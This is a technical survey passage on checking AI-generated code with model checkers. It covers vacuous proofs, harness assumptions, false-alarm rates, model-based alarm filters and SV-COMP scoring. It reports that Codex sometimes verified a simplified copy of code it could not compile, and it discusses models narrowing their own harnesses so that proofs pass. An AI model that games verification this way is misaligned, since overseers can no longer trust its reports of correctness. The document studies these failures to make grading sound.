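Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined 2,005 sets of harnesses and settings from 24 open-source projects, half of which use CBMC and half Kani. People wrote most of the sets, since only 5.2% show signs of AI assistance.

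The median harness has seven lines, and 63% of harnesses contain at least one assumption about the inputs. Loop bounds appear in 54%, and among those the median largest bound is two, which allows one complete iteration. Every project had unwinding assertions on, and they failed in only two cases, so the low bounds rarely cut an execution short. Either the loops are that short, or the harnesses allow only inputs that keep them short. Kolyakov and colleagues say it is unclear whether the harness writers' choices are sufficient or mainly reduce the work verification takes.

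They also found specification errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of the 35 still passed. The count may be incomplete because a language model flagged suspicious properties and one of the researchers then reviewed them.

In 24 of the 35 harnesses, the mistake is in the property. For example, a harness in s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of the encryption protocol TLS, asserts `(hi << 8) | lo == *dest`. C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the assertion holds whenever `hi` is not zero, even if the result is wrong. Such mistakes weaken a functional check but leave the generic checks intact. The other 11 harnesses have faulty conditions for which cases to check. These conditions can affect generic checks too, because a tool checks nothing in an execution that the harness excludes.

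One of the 11 is in x86_64, a Rust library for low-level control of Intel and AMD processors. With shortened names, it contains:

```rust
let p = addr != A || addr != B;    // A and B differ
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

No address can equal both A and B, so at least one of the inequalities always holds and `p` is always true. In the proof that expects no panic, `panic_mode` is false. The assumption then requires true to equal false, which excludes every input. Kani reported success, and would have done so even if the function panicked on every address. In the proof that expects a panic, the same line excludes nothing, so it doesn't limit the proof to the special addresses.

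Eleven harnesses out of 2,005 is about half a percent, which is reassuring for mature projects with experienced maintainers. It is weak evidence about harnesses that a language model writes for its own code.

### Detecting a vacuous proof

The simplest defence is a reachability probe, an assertion that must fail if any execution reaches it. If `assert(0)` passes when placed directly after the call to `find`, no execution reached that point. The probe would expose both the contradictory assumption and the x86_64 mistake.

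*KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes KaPilot, a tool that uses language models to write Kani contracts for unsafe Rust functions. To detect proofs that pass without checking anything, KaPilot automatically adds the guarantee "false" after each successful proof and runs Kani again. Kani already records whether an execution reaches each annotation, but Wang and colleagues found it tedious to read this from the log.

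The probe caught a mistake in a contract for `as_flattened`, which presents a list of arrays as one long list. The total length can overflow only if the elements take up no memory, so the correct requirement is "if the elements have size zero, the length must fit". The model wrote "the elements have size zero and the length fits". For ordinary elements that requirement is always false, so the proof passed, even with the guarantee "false" added. KaPilot reported the problem to the model, which corrected the contract.

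A probe can show only that at least one execution reaches it. With n ≤ 1,000, many executions do, so the probe fails, as it should, but doesn't reveal the overflow.

A cover statement can be more specific, because it checks whether some execution reaches a line with a given condition true. With the condition n > 1,000,000, it would reveal that the harness never tests long arrays. But somebody has to think of the condition, and an author who forgot about long arrays probably won't. A grader could instead derive cover statements from the task, such as one for the longest permitted array and one for an `x` that is absent.

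Coverage reports don't require such foresight, because they list every line that some permitted execution reaches. Among the 1,781 cases where Kolyakov and colleagues could measure coverage, the median was 98% of the reachable lines. Coverage was below half in 124 cases, but only eight of those were vacuous. Another 63 deliberately tested a narrow scenario, and in 46 the coverage tool had counted functions that it should have left out. Low coverage is therefore a reason to inspect a harness, but not enough to reject it. High coverage also proves little, since with n ≤ 1,000 the harness covers every line of the overflowing `find`, including the one that overflows on longer arrays.

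A grader can also count the checks. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system in which language models propose contracts and a model checker tests them. BMC-Agent treats a success with zero checked conditions as inconclusive. This catches runs in which the tool had nothing to check, but it misses a harness with contradictory assumptions, because that harness still contains all its checks.

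A higher count of verified properties can also be misleading. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) compared its harness generator with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's proofs covered 58 lines of code on average, compared with 109 for AutoSOUP's. Yet the verifier reported 465 verified properties per proof for Codex and 370 for AutoSOUP, because it counts checks in unreached code as verified.

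The most direct way to test a harness is to mutate the code by planting a fault and see whether the proof fails. The faulty versions of `find` can be used for this. If the overflowing version passes, the harness is too narrow, regardless of its coverage. Mutation is the only one of these defences that reveals the limit of 1,000 without anyone having to ask about array lengths, but someone still has to choose a suitable fault, and each fault requires another run.

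Random changes to the code don't work well here. Wang and colleagues point out that a change can alter a function's result without causing a panic or a memory error, as the stub version of `find` shows. So the planted faults have to break a generic property, as `hi = n` does.

### When is an added assumption acceptable?

Harness authors often add assumptions to remove false alarms. Assuming that `a` has n readable elements, for example, removes a false alarm about `a[mid]`. But an assumption can also remove the report of a real fault, and the model checker can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't analyze the function's callers.

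Sun and colleagues therefore set four conditions on any assumption that BMC-Agent adds to remove a counterexample it has judged spurious:

- *Effective:* the assumption excludes that counterexample.
- *Satisfiable:* some input still meets all the assumptions.
- *Non-deleting:* if the assumption excludes any other counterexample, BMC-Agent has judged that one spurious as well.
- *Justified:* no known caller passes an input that the assumption excludes.

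The condition that `a` has n readable elements can meet all four. The limit n ≤ 1,000 easily meets the first two, since it rules out the overflow and still allows many inputs. Whether the limit is justified depends on the callers. If one of them searches two billion elements, the proof will miss a real fault because of the limit.

BMC-Agent only partly enforces the conditions. An added assumption is effective by construction, and an `assert(0)` probe can test whether it is satisfiable. The solver tests whether it is justified by checking it at each known call. The system doesn't enforce the non-deleting condition, because an assumption may exclude counterexamples that the solver never listed. Sun and colleagues prove that justification alone preserves every counterexample that a known caller can produce. In a test on an operating system written largely by AI, the guard rejected 95 proposed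 assumptions over 611 rounds of revision.

The restriction to known callers is serious because other programs can call a public function with inputs that no caller in the project uses. A function written for a benchmark may have no callers at all, so the justification has to come from the task statement.

### Who should write the harness?

Someone has to write a harness for every graded function, and researchers have tried several ways to automate this.

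Kani's Autoharness generates harnesses without a language model, by giving each parameter an arbitrary value of its type and calling the function. The Amazon-led campaign to verify Rust's standard library uses such harnesses alongside contracts written by experts. An automatic harness adds no conditions beyond the parameter types, so it can't introduce a contradiction, although a faulty contract still could. Autoharness must be able to build a value of each type, which often fails for types that a project defines itself. It also reports faults on inputs that a function was never meant to receive.

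*HarnessLLM*, by three of the KaPilot researchers (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026), starts from tests that developers have already written. A language model isolates each call in a test, removes the assertion about the result and turns the constants into parameters, which the harness then gives arbitrary values. To check that the call is still the same, HarnessLLM runs it with the original constants and compares which functions execute. It also rejects harnesses that redefine the project's own types, which models sometimes do to make the code compile.

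HarnessLLM produced 294 harnesses for nine Rust libraries, while Autoharness handled 41% of the same calls. To count as a success, a harness only had to compile. The replay matched for about 95% of the calls on average. HarnessLLM is supposed to drop the others, but the reported totals include harnesses for them. Wang and colleagues describe no check for vacuous proofs, and the replay doesn't test the assumptions in the finished harness.

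Kani found six bugs with these harnesses, all in one PDF library, and the developers have fixed five. In the example shown, the model had limited the input to fewer than ten bytes, and unwinding assertions were off. Kani still found a read past the end of the data, but a pass under the same settings would have been weak evidence that the code was safe.

KaPilot uses Autoharness where it can, and a model supplies the parameters that Autoharness can't build. Its main safeguard is to withhold the function's source code from the model that writes the contract. That model works from a list of safety requirements that another model extracts from the documentation. Wang and colleagues argue that a contract derived from faulty code tends to inherit the fault.

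The researchers tested KaPilot with GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on 54 functions that have expert contracts from the standard library campaign. The proof failed for 6 functions. Of the 48 contracts that passed Kani, two of the researchers judged 31 at least as good as the experts' and 17 incomplete or vacuous. So even with a vacuity probe, about a third of the successful proofs established less than they should have. Most of these 17 contracts guaranteed too little about the result, which matters less when the goal is to show that code doesn't crash. An overly strict requirement is more dangerous for a grader, and 7 of the 48 contracts had one.

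AutoSOUP generates harnesses for C code in embedded operating systems. An ordinary program controls each step and gives the language model small tasks. AutoSOUP accepts a new assumption only if it removes the reported fault without lowering coverage or the number of checked properties. The model then examines the function's callers, and if one of them can violate the assumption and cause the fault, AutoSOUP reports an error. This check resembles BMC-Agent's test for justification, but uses a language model to read the code instead of a solver.

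Amusuo and colleagues tested AutoSOUP by putting 60 publicly known vulnerabilities back into the code, in effect mutation testing with real faults. AutoSOUP's proofs exposed 40 of them. Codex, which received the same goal and quality criteria but no method, exposed 17. Only 31.6% of its harnesses compiled and called the intended function, against 93% for AutoSOUP. When Codex couldn't get the real code to compile or verify, it often wrote a simplified copy and verified that instead. In 14 cases it missed the vulnerability because its model of the surrounding program was inaccurate. AutoSOUP took about two hours and \$3 per function, against ten minutes and \$0.80 for Codex.

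These results bear on whether a model should write the harness for its own code. One reason to allow it is that the author of a program has information that a type signature doesn't show, such as how to build a valid value or which inputs an internal function is meant to take. A grader that guesses this information will fail correct code. It is also infeasible to write harnesses by hand for every helper function in every generated program.

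One line in a harness can turn a failure into a pass, and if that line only narrows the inputs, a probe won't detect it. Codex verified copies of code it hadn't written and had no stake in. A model that didn't account for very long arrays when it wrote `(lo + hi) / 2` may well omit them from the harness too, without any intent to cheat.

It is probably best to divide the work, with the grader writing the harness for the function that the task asks for, using only the signature and the input limits in the task statement. The grader writes the harness before seeing any solution and uses it for all of them. Running it first on a few deliberately faulty programs would expose assumptions that are too narrow.

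The model can then write contracts for its internal functions, as long as the tool checks each requirement wherever the program calls the function. If the model declares that a helper accepts at most 1,000 elements, but the main function can pass it more, the proof of the main function fails. So a strict requirement no longer hides a fault, because the model's own code has to meet it.

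## How many of the reported faults are real?

A grader who builds a harness from a signature and a task statement can still allow inputs that no caller would pass, and the tool may then report a fault in correct code. The tool causes other false alarms on its own. Graders also get many accurate warnings that don't concern crashes.

### Where the unhelpful reports come from

Over-approximation causes false alarms even when the harness is perfect. It caused the alarm about `a[mid]` in the correct `find`, where merging the two outcomes of the first round added the impossible pair `lo` = 50 and `hi` = 48. A more precise analysis can remove such an alarm without any new information about the program.

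Other reports may be false alarms because the harness lacks facts about callers and inputs. Suppose a harness calls the correct `find` with an array of three elements and n = 10. The first midpoint is 4, so the function reads `a[4]`, past the end of the array. The tool is right about the bad read, and anyone can reproduce it by running the call. The report is a false alarm only if no real caller passes a wrong length, and a more precise tool can't determine that.

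AI-written code may be especially prone to such reports. Sun and colleagues observe, without giving figures, that models often leave safety checks to a function's callers instead of putting them in the function itself. Their example is `read_u32`, a helper adapted from VibeOS, the largely AI-written operating system on which they tested BMC-Agent. The helper reads four bytes through a pointer without checking that they exist. A model checker that examines only the helper reports a bad read, even though every caller in the example checks the length first.

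Style warnings are usually true, so they aren't false alarms. A variable reported as unused really is unused, but it won't crash the program. In VulBench-CPP, nearly every program received a clang-tidy suggestion about performance or modern C++ style, so Mahmud and colleagues counted only the diagnostics about likely bugs. A grader that rejected programs for any clang-tidy message would have to turn those rules off to avoid rejecting almost all of them.

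*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common the first two causes are. It examined 58 false alarms in Android drivers that its Eva-based system had failed to remove. Eva's imprecision contributed to 22. Missing or wrong facts about the surrounding program came up 34 times: 21 concerned called functions that the analysis modelled only roughly, 9 checks in callers, and 4 badly constructed objects. Some alarms had more than one cause. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), which used a language model to sort 5,896 false positives, also found that both traditional and model-based detectors often go wrong because they don't follow function calls far enough.

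### What a flag is worth

In an invented example, 10% of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a tool flags 90% of the faulty programs and 30% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 360 flagged programs are faulty, so the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 25%. With p for the share of faulty programs, r for the share of those that the tool catches and f for the share of clean programs that it flags, the calculation is

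precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Clean programs outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so even a moderate false-alarm rate makes most reported faults false. A pass is more informative, since only 10 of the 640 programs that passed (1.6%) are faulty.

Precision also changes with the collection of programs. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, had language models judge 2,786 SV-COMP tasks on memory safety, leaks and overflow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 4 of the 1,266 faulty programs but flagged 354 of the 1,520 clean ones, which gives a precision of 78%. If only 10% of the programs had been faulty, the same error rates would have given about 32%. (One sentence in the paper defines a "positive" as a safe program, but its scoring formula and discussion only make sense if a positive is a violation, as assumed here.)

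Someone who only wants to compare two models may hope that the false alarms cancel out. The share of programs that the tool flags is

f + p·(r − f)

If f and r are the same for both models, subtracting one flagged share from the other cancels f. With fault rates of 10% and 20%, the tool in the example flags 36% and 42%. The ranking is right, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, and the worse model no longer appears to have twice the fault rate of the other.

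False alarms bias the comparison if their rate, f, depends on which model wrote the code. Suppose the tool flags 40% of the better model's clean programs, perhaps because they are longer, and still flags 30% of the worse model's. It then flags 45% of all programs from the better model and 42% from the worse one, which reverses the ranking.

False-alarm rates can vary widely with the type of code. In Li and Song's tests, Sonnet 4.6 flagged 11% of the clean programs in Juliet, a set of short synthetic tests, but 44% of clean programs built around data structures such as linked lists. A model that often uses linked lists could therefore get more false alarms for equally safe code. To detect such a bias, a grader could have someone review a random sample of flagged programs from each model.

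### An overflow at n = INT_MIN

VulBench-CPP contains a program by Gemma for a contest task called "Bear and Raspberry". It begins like this:

```cpp
int n, c;
cin >> n >> c;
vector<int> x(n);
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i) cin >> x[i];
for (int d = 0; d < n - 1; ++d) { ... }
```

ESBMC fails the program because `n - 1` overflows when n is `INT_MIN`, the smallest `int` (−2³¹). As a grade for this task, the verdict is a false alarm, because n is the number of values that follow and the task excludes negative numbers. Neither cppcheck nor clang-tidy warns about the program, and no public test triggers a sanitizer. Mahmud and colleagues present the case as one where formal verification catches what the other tools miss, although they acknowledge that the input is outside the task's limits.

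ESBMC lets any number read from standard input take any value of its type, so when a program does arithmetic on its input, ESBMC can report a fault that occurs only on inputs the task excludes. Mahmud and colleagues turned off the check for division by zero for this reason but left the overflow check on. Overflow accounts for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs that ESBMC failed, and nobody has counted how many of those overflows occur only on excluded inputs.

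Small coding habits can also affect the result. Writing the loop condition as `d + 1 < n` gives the same loop for every permitted n and avoids this alarm, but adding the task's input limits as assumptions is more reliable.

Tihanyi and colleagues claimed in the first FormAI paper that counterexamples rule out false positives, and that a failed verdict makes it "100% certain" that the program violates a property. That claim can be consistent with calling the `INT_MIN` report a false alarm. Tihanyi and colleagues asked whether any input at all could make the program break the property, whereas a contest grader needs to know whether a permitted input can. Nobody had set limits on the inputs to FormAI's program that adds two numbers, so its overflow is a real fault.

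The claim is too strong even for the question it addresses, because it assumes that ESBMC models the program correctly. Running ESBMC on the FormAI programs exposed seven bugs in ESBMC, which its developers fixed. The `INT_MIN` counterexample may also come from an incorrect model. In a real run, `vector<int> x(n)` throws an exception if `n` is negative, so the program would stop before it computed `n - 1`. ESBMC 8.0 replaces the C++ standard library with its own models, and its model of `vector` probably leaves out that exception.

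### From 3,670 counterexamples to 21 faults

Running the compiled program on the counterexample's input would have revealed the problem with `vector`. BMC-Agent includes such a replay among the four stages that a counterexample goes through before the system reports it:

1. **Callee feasibility.** To keep the formula small, BMC-Agent replaces many called functions with stubs that may return anything their contracts allow. This stage puts the real functions back, fixes the inputs to the counterexample's values and runs the model checker again.
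2. **Input reachability.** The solver checks whether a caller can supply those inputs, then whether that caller's own callers can supply what it needs, and so on up the chain. It checks each link separately, so the links may not all be possible in one execution.
3. **Dynamic replay.** A language model writes a program that starts at the top of the chain. BMC-Agent compiles and runs it, and counts a crash only if it happens during or after the call to the suspect function.
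4. **Realism audit.** Fixed rules discard known artefacts, such as those caused by loop unrolling. A language model then reads the source and judges whether the failure could happen in the deployed system.

Sun and colleagues report these counts for VibeOS, which has about 15,000 lines of C:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Functions analysed | 600 |
| Raw counterexamples | 3,670 |
| Groups with the same function and type of property | 785 |
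| Function and property pairs that reached the realism audit | 161 |
| Candidates reported | 43 |
| Faults confirmed by reading the source | 21 |

About half of the final reports were therefore real, after extensive filtering. A grader that failed a function for any raw counterexample would have relied on much weaker evidence. However, the table doesn't show that all the discarded counterexamples were false. Replay on an ordinary computer can miss a fault that appears only on the target hardware, and one group may contain several distinct faults. Sun and colleagues also did the final review themselves.

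The validation stages help find faults as well as discard false alarms. On 47 of the functions, the full system confirmed 11 faults. Without replay, it found 7 of them. Without the realism audit, it found only 1, because the audit's verdicts also guide the repair of contracts. This comparison favours the full system, since its 11 faults are the reference list and any other faults found by the reduced versions would not count.

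Sun and colleagues also ran FM-Agent, an earlier system in which a language model infers the contracts and judges whether the code meets them. FM-Agent reported 120 candidates, of which 20 (17%) were real. BMC-Agent's 49% is not directly comparable, because FM-Agent reports each function once, while BMC-Agent can report several faults in one function. FM-Agent's confirmed faults are in 20 functions and BMC-Agent's are in 13, with only four functions in common.

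| Type of confirmed fault | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow, truncation or invalid shift | 11 | 13 |
| Out-of-bounds access or invalid pointer | 2 | 7 |
| Broken promise to callers, or steps in the wrong order | 6 | 0 |
| Unchecked field in a network packet | 1 | 1 |

Generic checks miss most of the six faults in the third row. For example, one function reports success after part of a sound failed to play. Finding this fault requires some idea of what the return value should mean, which FM-Agent gets from its inferred contracts. BMC-Agent did better on memory errors, where a solver can search for the exact values that cause a failure.

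### Alarm rates without known faults

Counting a sound analyser's alarms is much easier than finding out which are true. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Eva finished analysing 145 of 355 C files and raised 0.29 alarms per completed file on average, with at most three in any file. That is little work for a human reviewer, but the count doesn't show how many alarms were false. Eva also reached a median of only 81% of the statements in those files, and it raises no alarms in code it doesn't reach.

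The same paper gives an average of 0.12 alarms over all 355 files. This lower figure counts each of the 210 failed analyses as zero alarms, so Eva's failures make the code look cleaner. A grader that averages alarm counts should exclude failed analyses and report them separately.

*Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) describes an automatic measure of precision that doesn't require knowing the number of true bugs. The developers of Mopsa, another static analyser, use it to notice when a change makes the analyser worse. The measure works for comparing two versions of a tool on the same code, but a grader also needs to know how often a flagged program is faulty.

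### Letting a language model filter the alarms

Many teams now ask a language model to read each warning and dismiss the false ones. Correctly dismissing a warning is harder than confirming a fault, because it requires showing that no execution can trigger the fault.

Li and colleagues describe a real driver fault that both a model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed. The code rejects a value above 16, copies it into an `int` and uses the copy as the limit of a loop that writes to an array of 16 elements. The check is insufficient because the original value is a 64-bit number that may be negative. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check and becomes 17 in the 32-bit `int`, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

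EVIDENT uses Eva to check whether a warning is false. A language model writes a harness for the code around the warning, and every numeric input must range over all values of its type. EVIDENT then checks that the harness doesn't narrow the inputs before the call, that Eva reaches the suspect operation, and that the harness doesn't bypass part of the path in the original warning. It dismisses the warning only if the harness passes these checks and Eva shows that the fault can't occur. If Eva runs out of time, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

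Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real faults. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier model-based filter, and with Codex. All results below use GPT-5.5.

| Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real faults dismissed (of 40) | Real share of remaining warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 41% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% |
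| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real faults | 123 | 11 | 44% |

The remaining warnings are about equally reliable in all four cases, but the filters that let a model decide which warnings to dismiss lost between 28% and 45% of the real faults. This loss is hard to see in overall accuracy, which is 76.5% for BugLens and 71.0% for EVIDENT, because a dismissed fault and a surviving false alarm each count as one error.

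Other experiments support leaving the decision to Eva. When GPT-5.5 saw EVIDENT's harnesses and Eva's results and made the final decision itself, it dismissed four real faults and removed slightly fewer false alarms than when Eva decided. Three of the four mistakes involved C's integer rules. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input ranges and nothing checked the harness, Eva's verdicts led to nine real faults being dismissed, eight because the ranges were too narrow.

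EVIDENT's perfect record should be treated with some caution. Li and colleagues developed its harness checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different language model, and 39 of the 40 real faults came from one detector. Even if the faults were independent, no misses among 40 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%. EVIDENT also takes about ten minutes and costs about $0.50 per warning, which is a lot for a grader with thousands of programs to check.

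A model that reviews code can also miss real faults when a tool wrongly indicates that the code is safe. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions with notes from a static analyser, some of which they had falsified. Across 11 model configurations, false notes that a missing safety check was present reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that an existing check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

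Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao got better results by using a separate call to compare each note with the code, then telling the reviewing model which notes were wrong. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was about half as large and not statistically significant. A bare "success" from a bounded check with unwinding assertions off could be a similar false assurance, so the reviewing model should also be given the bound and the settings.

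## Can the rules of the software verification competition grade generated code?

Nobody knows the correct verdict for most generated programs, so we can't measure how often a verifier is wrong about them. SV-COMP, the yearly competition between verification tools, avoids this problem because each task consists of a program, a property and the verdict the organisers already know to be correct. The tool answers "true" if it finds that the property holds and "false" if it finds a violation, or it gives up. In 2026 the organisers ran 61 verifiers for C and 11 for Java, according to Beyer and Strejček.

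### What the properties cover

SV-COMP's task list for 2026 gives a one-line check for each property. For termination in C it is:

```
CHECK( init(main()), LTL(F end) )
```

`init(main())` means that the program starts with a call to `main`. LTL (linear temporal logic) is a notation for statements about an execution over time, in which `G` means "at every point" and `F` means "at some point". The other C properties change only the formula, and memory safety has three such lines. The Java checks start from `Main.main()`.

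| Property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `unreach-call` | `G ! call(reach_error())` | no execution calls `reach_error` |
| `valid-memsafety` | `G valid-free`, `G valid-deref`, `G valid-memtrack` | deallocations and pointer accesses are valid, and the program never loses track of allocated memory |
| `valid-memcleanup` | `G valid-memcleanup` | the program deallocates all memory before it ends |
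| `no-overflow` | `G ! overflow` | no operation on signed integers overflows |
| `no-data-race` | `G ! data-race` | the program has no data race |
| `termination` | `F end` | every execution reaches the end |
| `no-runtime-exception` (Java) | `G ! uncaught(java.lang.RuntimeException)` | no run-time exception goes uncaught |
| `valid-assert` (Java) | `G assert` | no assertion fails |

A C program can satisfy all six C properties and still crash, because none of them covers division by zero. In Java the same mistake throws a run-time exception, so `no-runtime-exception` covers it.

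`unreach-call` is specific to each program, because somebody has to decide where the program calls `reach_error`. To check the positions that `find` returns, a task author could write `if (r >= 0 && a[r] != x) reach_error();`, which restates part of the functional specification. The property is therefore of little use to a grader without functional specifications, but it is the only one used in the largest C category, which has 14,375 of the 36,402 tasks.

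A program that keeps a global table until it exits satisfies `valid-memtrack`, because it still has a pointer to the table, but violates `valid-memcleanup`. The operating system reclaims the memory at exit, so a grader of short programs can leave out the cleanup property.

Under SV-COMP's 2024 rules for C programs, calling `exit` or `abort` also counts as reaching the end of the program, so a program that always stops with an error satisfies `termination`.

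### Evidence for a verdict

A tool can give the right answer for the wrong reason, so the competition asks for a witness, a file of evidence that a second tool, called a validator, can check. A violation witness describes a failing execution. For an endless loop, the 2024 rules require a path to some location and allow a second path from there back to it. For the looping version of `find` with the array {5} and x = 7, the first path would lead to the top of the loop, and the second would go once around it with `lo` and `hi` unchanged. A correctness witness contains facts, such as loop invariants, that help to repeat a proof.

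A verifier has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. A validator has 1.5 minutes to check a violation witness and 5 minutes to check a correctness witness. The limit for correctness witnesses used to be 15 minutes, and Beyer and Strejček hope the cut will lead to witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to solve.

A correct answer earns no points if the rules require a witness and no validator confirms that witness. For this reason, ESBMC-kind, a version of ESBMC that uses k-induction, lost the points for 2,456 of its 9,729 correct answers in the `unreach-call` category, about a quarter.

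However, the competition doesn't require witnesses for some "true" verdicts that matter for crash-freedom. In the regular categories, a "false" verdict always needs a confirmed witness. A "true" verdict needs one for overflow in single-threaded programs, but not for memory safety, memory cleanup, termination or Java run-time exceptions, because the witness formats or the validators aren't ready. In those cases, a "true" verdict counts as correct if it matches the expected answer. A grader of generated code has no expected answer, so it would have to trust the verifier's proof of memory safety.

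Validators also make mistakes. CPAchecker solved 9,181 validation tasks for memory-safety violations in the oldest witness format, but it confirmed 21 wrong witnesses and rejected 28 correct ones. Beyer and Strejček caution that such counts are not fully objective, because a vote among the validators often determines which witnesses are correct.

### How sure a tool must be to answer

The 2026 scoring table has been in use since 2021:

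| Answer | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "true" | +2 | −32 |
| "false" | +1 | −16 |
| no answer | 0 | 0 |

A correct proof earns more than a correct "false" because the organisers expect proofs to be harder. Suppose a tool's answer has probability p of being right. Its expected score is then:

```
"true":   2p - 32(1 - p) = 34p - 32    positive if p > 32/34
"false":   p - 16(1 - p) = 17p - 16    positive if p > 16/17
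```

Both fractions equal about 94.1%, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being wrong is less than 1 in 17. The penalty for a missed fault is twice that for a false alarm, but the reward for a correct proof is also twice that for a correctly reported fault, so the required confidence is the same. In general, a reward of r and a penalty of c give a confidence threshold of c/(r + c). Requiring 99% confidence in every "true" would take a penalty 99 times the reward.

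This calculation assumes that a validator confirms every right answer. If validators confirm only a share s of them, the threshold for both answers rises to 16/(16 + s). At the 75% that ESBMC-kind achieved for `unreach-call`, the threshold would be 95.5%.

The organisers chose high penalties so that random answers would give a negative total. But a tool that always answers "true" can still get a positive total if almost every program is safe. According to SV-COMP's results page, 712 of the 745 tasks on Java run-time exceptions are safe, or 95.6%. "True" needs no witness in this category, so a program that printed "true" without reading its input would score 2 · 712 − 32 · 33 = 368 points. Java-Ranger, an older verifier that its developers no longer enter, scored 343. A grader choosing a verifier could likewise overrate one that always answers "true" if nearly all the trial programs were safe.

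### Results in 2026

These are the top three tools in Beyer and Strejček's results for each of the generic C properties that matter most here. The percentages are shares of all tasks in the category.

| Category | Tool | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety (4,145 tasks) | Symbiotic | 3,834 (92%) | 0 | 2 |
| | CPAchecker | 3,814 (92%) | 1 | 0 |
| | UAutomizer | 2,226 (54%) | 0 | 0 |
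| Overflow (8,218 tasks) | UParalizer | 6,700 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
| | UAutomizer | 6,669 (81%) | 1 | 0 |
| | UTaipan | 6,572 (80%) | 0 | 0 |
| Termination (2,146 tasks) | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
| | UAutomizer | 1,558 (73%) | 0 | 0 |
| | AProVE | 1,011 (47%) | 0 | 0 |

The nine entries contain five wrong verdicts and about 34,000 solved tasks, so these tools are far more reliable than the 94% threshold requires.

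The shares of solved tasks are less impressive than they look because many of the tasks come from Juliet, the set of short synthetic tests that Li and Song also used. Juliet supplies 3,271 of the memory-safety tasks and 6,232 of the overflow tasks. CPAchecker earned every available point on Juliet's memory-safety tasks, which means it solved 543 of the other 874. Excluding Juliet lowers its share of solved memory-safety tasks from 92% to 62%.

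Scores on real software vary widely. Mopsa came first for overflow in BusyBox, a collection of Unix commands, with 14 of 100 possible points, and for memory safety in coreutils, which contains standard commands such as `ls`, with 26 of 231. ESBMC-kind scored −64 and −56 on the same tasks. These scores are relevant to FormAI and VulBench-CPP, which relied on ESBMC, although with different settings. On tasks that use uthash, a small library for hash tables, the best tools earned 50 of 54 points for overflow and 41 of 47 for memory safety.

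Infer, a popular static analyser that looks for likely bugs, scored −75,263 on Juliet's overflow tasks. A wrong verdict loses at most 32 points, so Infer must have given at least 2,352 wrong verdicts on the 6,232 tasks. Treating an empty report from a bug finder as a verdict of "true" is therefore risky.

Practice also helps explain the leading tools' low error rates. The tasks are public, and the organisers made 7.5 million runs during the training phase, seven times as many as in the final round. Teams could use the results to fix their tools or challenge an expected verdict, and tasks that changed after the deadline didn't count. This is a sensible way to settle disagreements about the meaning of C, but it means the five mistakes come from familiar programs with agreed verdicts. The error rate on newly generated code may well be higher.

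### Turning a generated function into a task

The property files, resource limits and witness checks work for any C program, whoever wrote it. The program first needs a `main` function that supplies its inputs. Leaving out the declarations, a task for `find` could look like this:

```c
int main(void) {
    int n = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
    int x = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
    if (n < 1) return 0;
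    int *a = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    __VERIFIER_nondet_memory(a, n * sizeof(int));
    find(a, n, x);
    free(a);
    return 0;
}
```

The first function can return any `int`. The second, which the competition introduced recently, fills a block of memory with arbitrary values. Beyer and Strejček want more tools to support it, so a grader should test whether its verifier does.

The past-the-end version of `find` violates `valid-deref` on this task, the overflowing version violates `no-overflow`, and the looping version violates `termination`. The stub and the correct version both satisfy every property.

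Small changes to the task can make correct code fail. Suppose `__VERIFIER_assume(n >= 1)` replaces the `if` statement. SV-COMP's 2024 rules define `__VERIFIER_assume` as a function that loops forever if its condition is false, so, taken literally, they would make the correct `find` violate `termination`. Similarly, if the processor setting makes sizes 32-bit, `n * sizeof(int)` wraps around once n reaches 2³⁰, so the harness allocates too little memory and the correct `find` reads past the end of it.

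The 2024 rules also assume that `malloc` always succeeds, so a program that never checks whether `malloc` returned null can pass under those rules but fail under the default settings of CBMC or ESBMC.

A script could probably do most of this preparation. ARG-V, a tool that contributed tasks in 2026, already turns Java projects from GitHub into verification tasks. Running the verification tools takes more computation. The final round used nine years of processor time for 1.07 million verification runs, or about four and a half minutes each. At that rate, checking a million generated programs for three properties would take about 25 years. A grader with less processor time would have to lower the limits, and the tools would then solve fewer tasks than in the competition.

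### Grading without known verdicts

The scoring table requires the expected verdict for each program, which a script can't supply. Deducting 32 points for a wrong proof, for example, requires knowing that the program was faulty. The table is also designed to compare verifiers on the same programs, whereas a grader compares programs using the same verifier. Zero is a fair score for a verifier that abstains, but it doesn't determine what score the program should receive.

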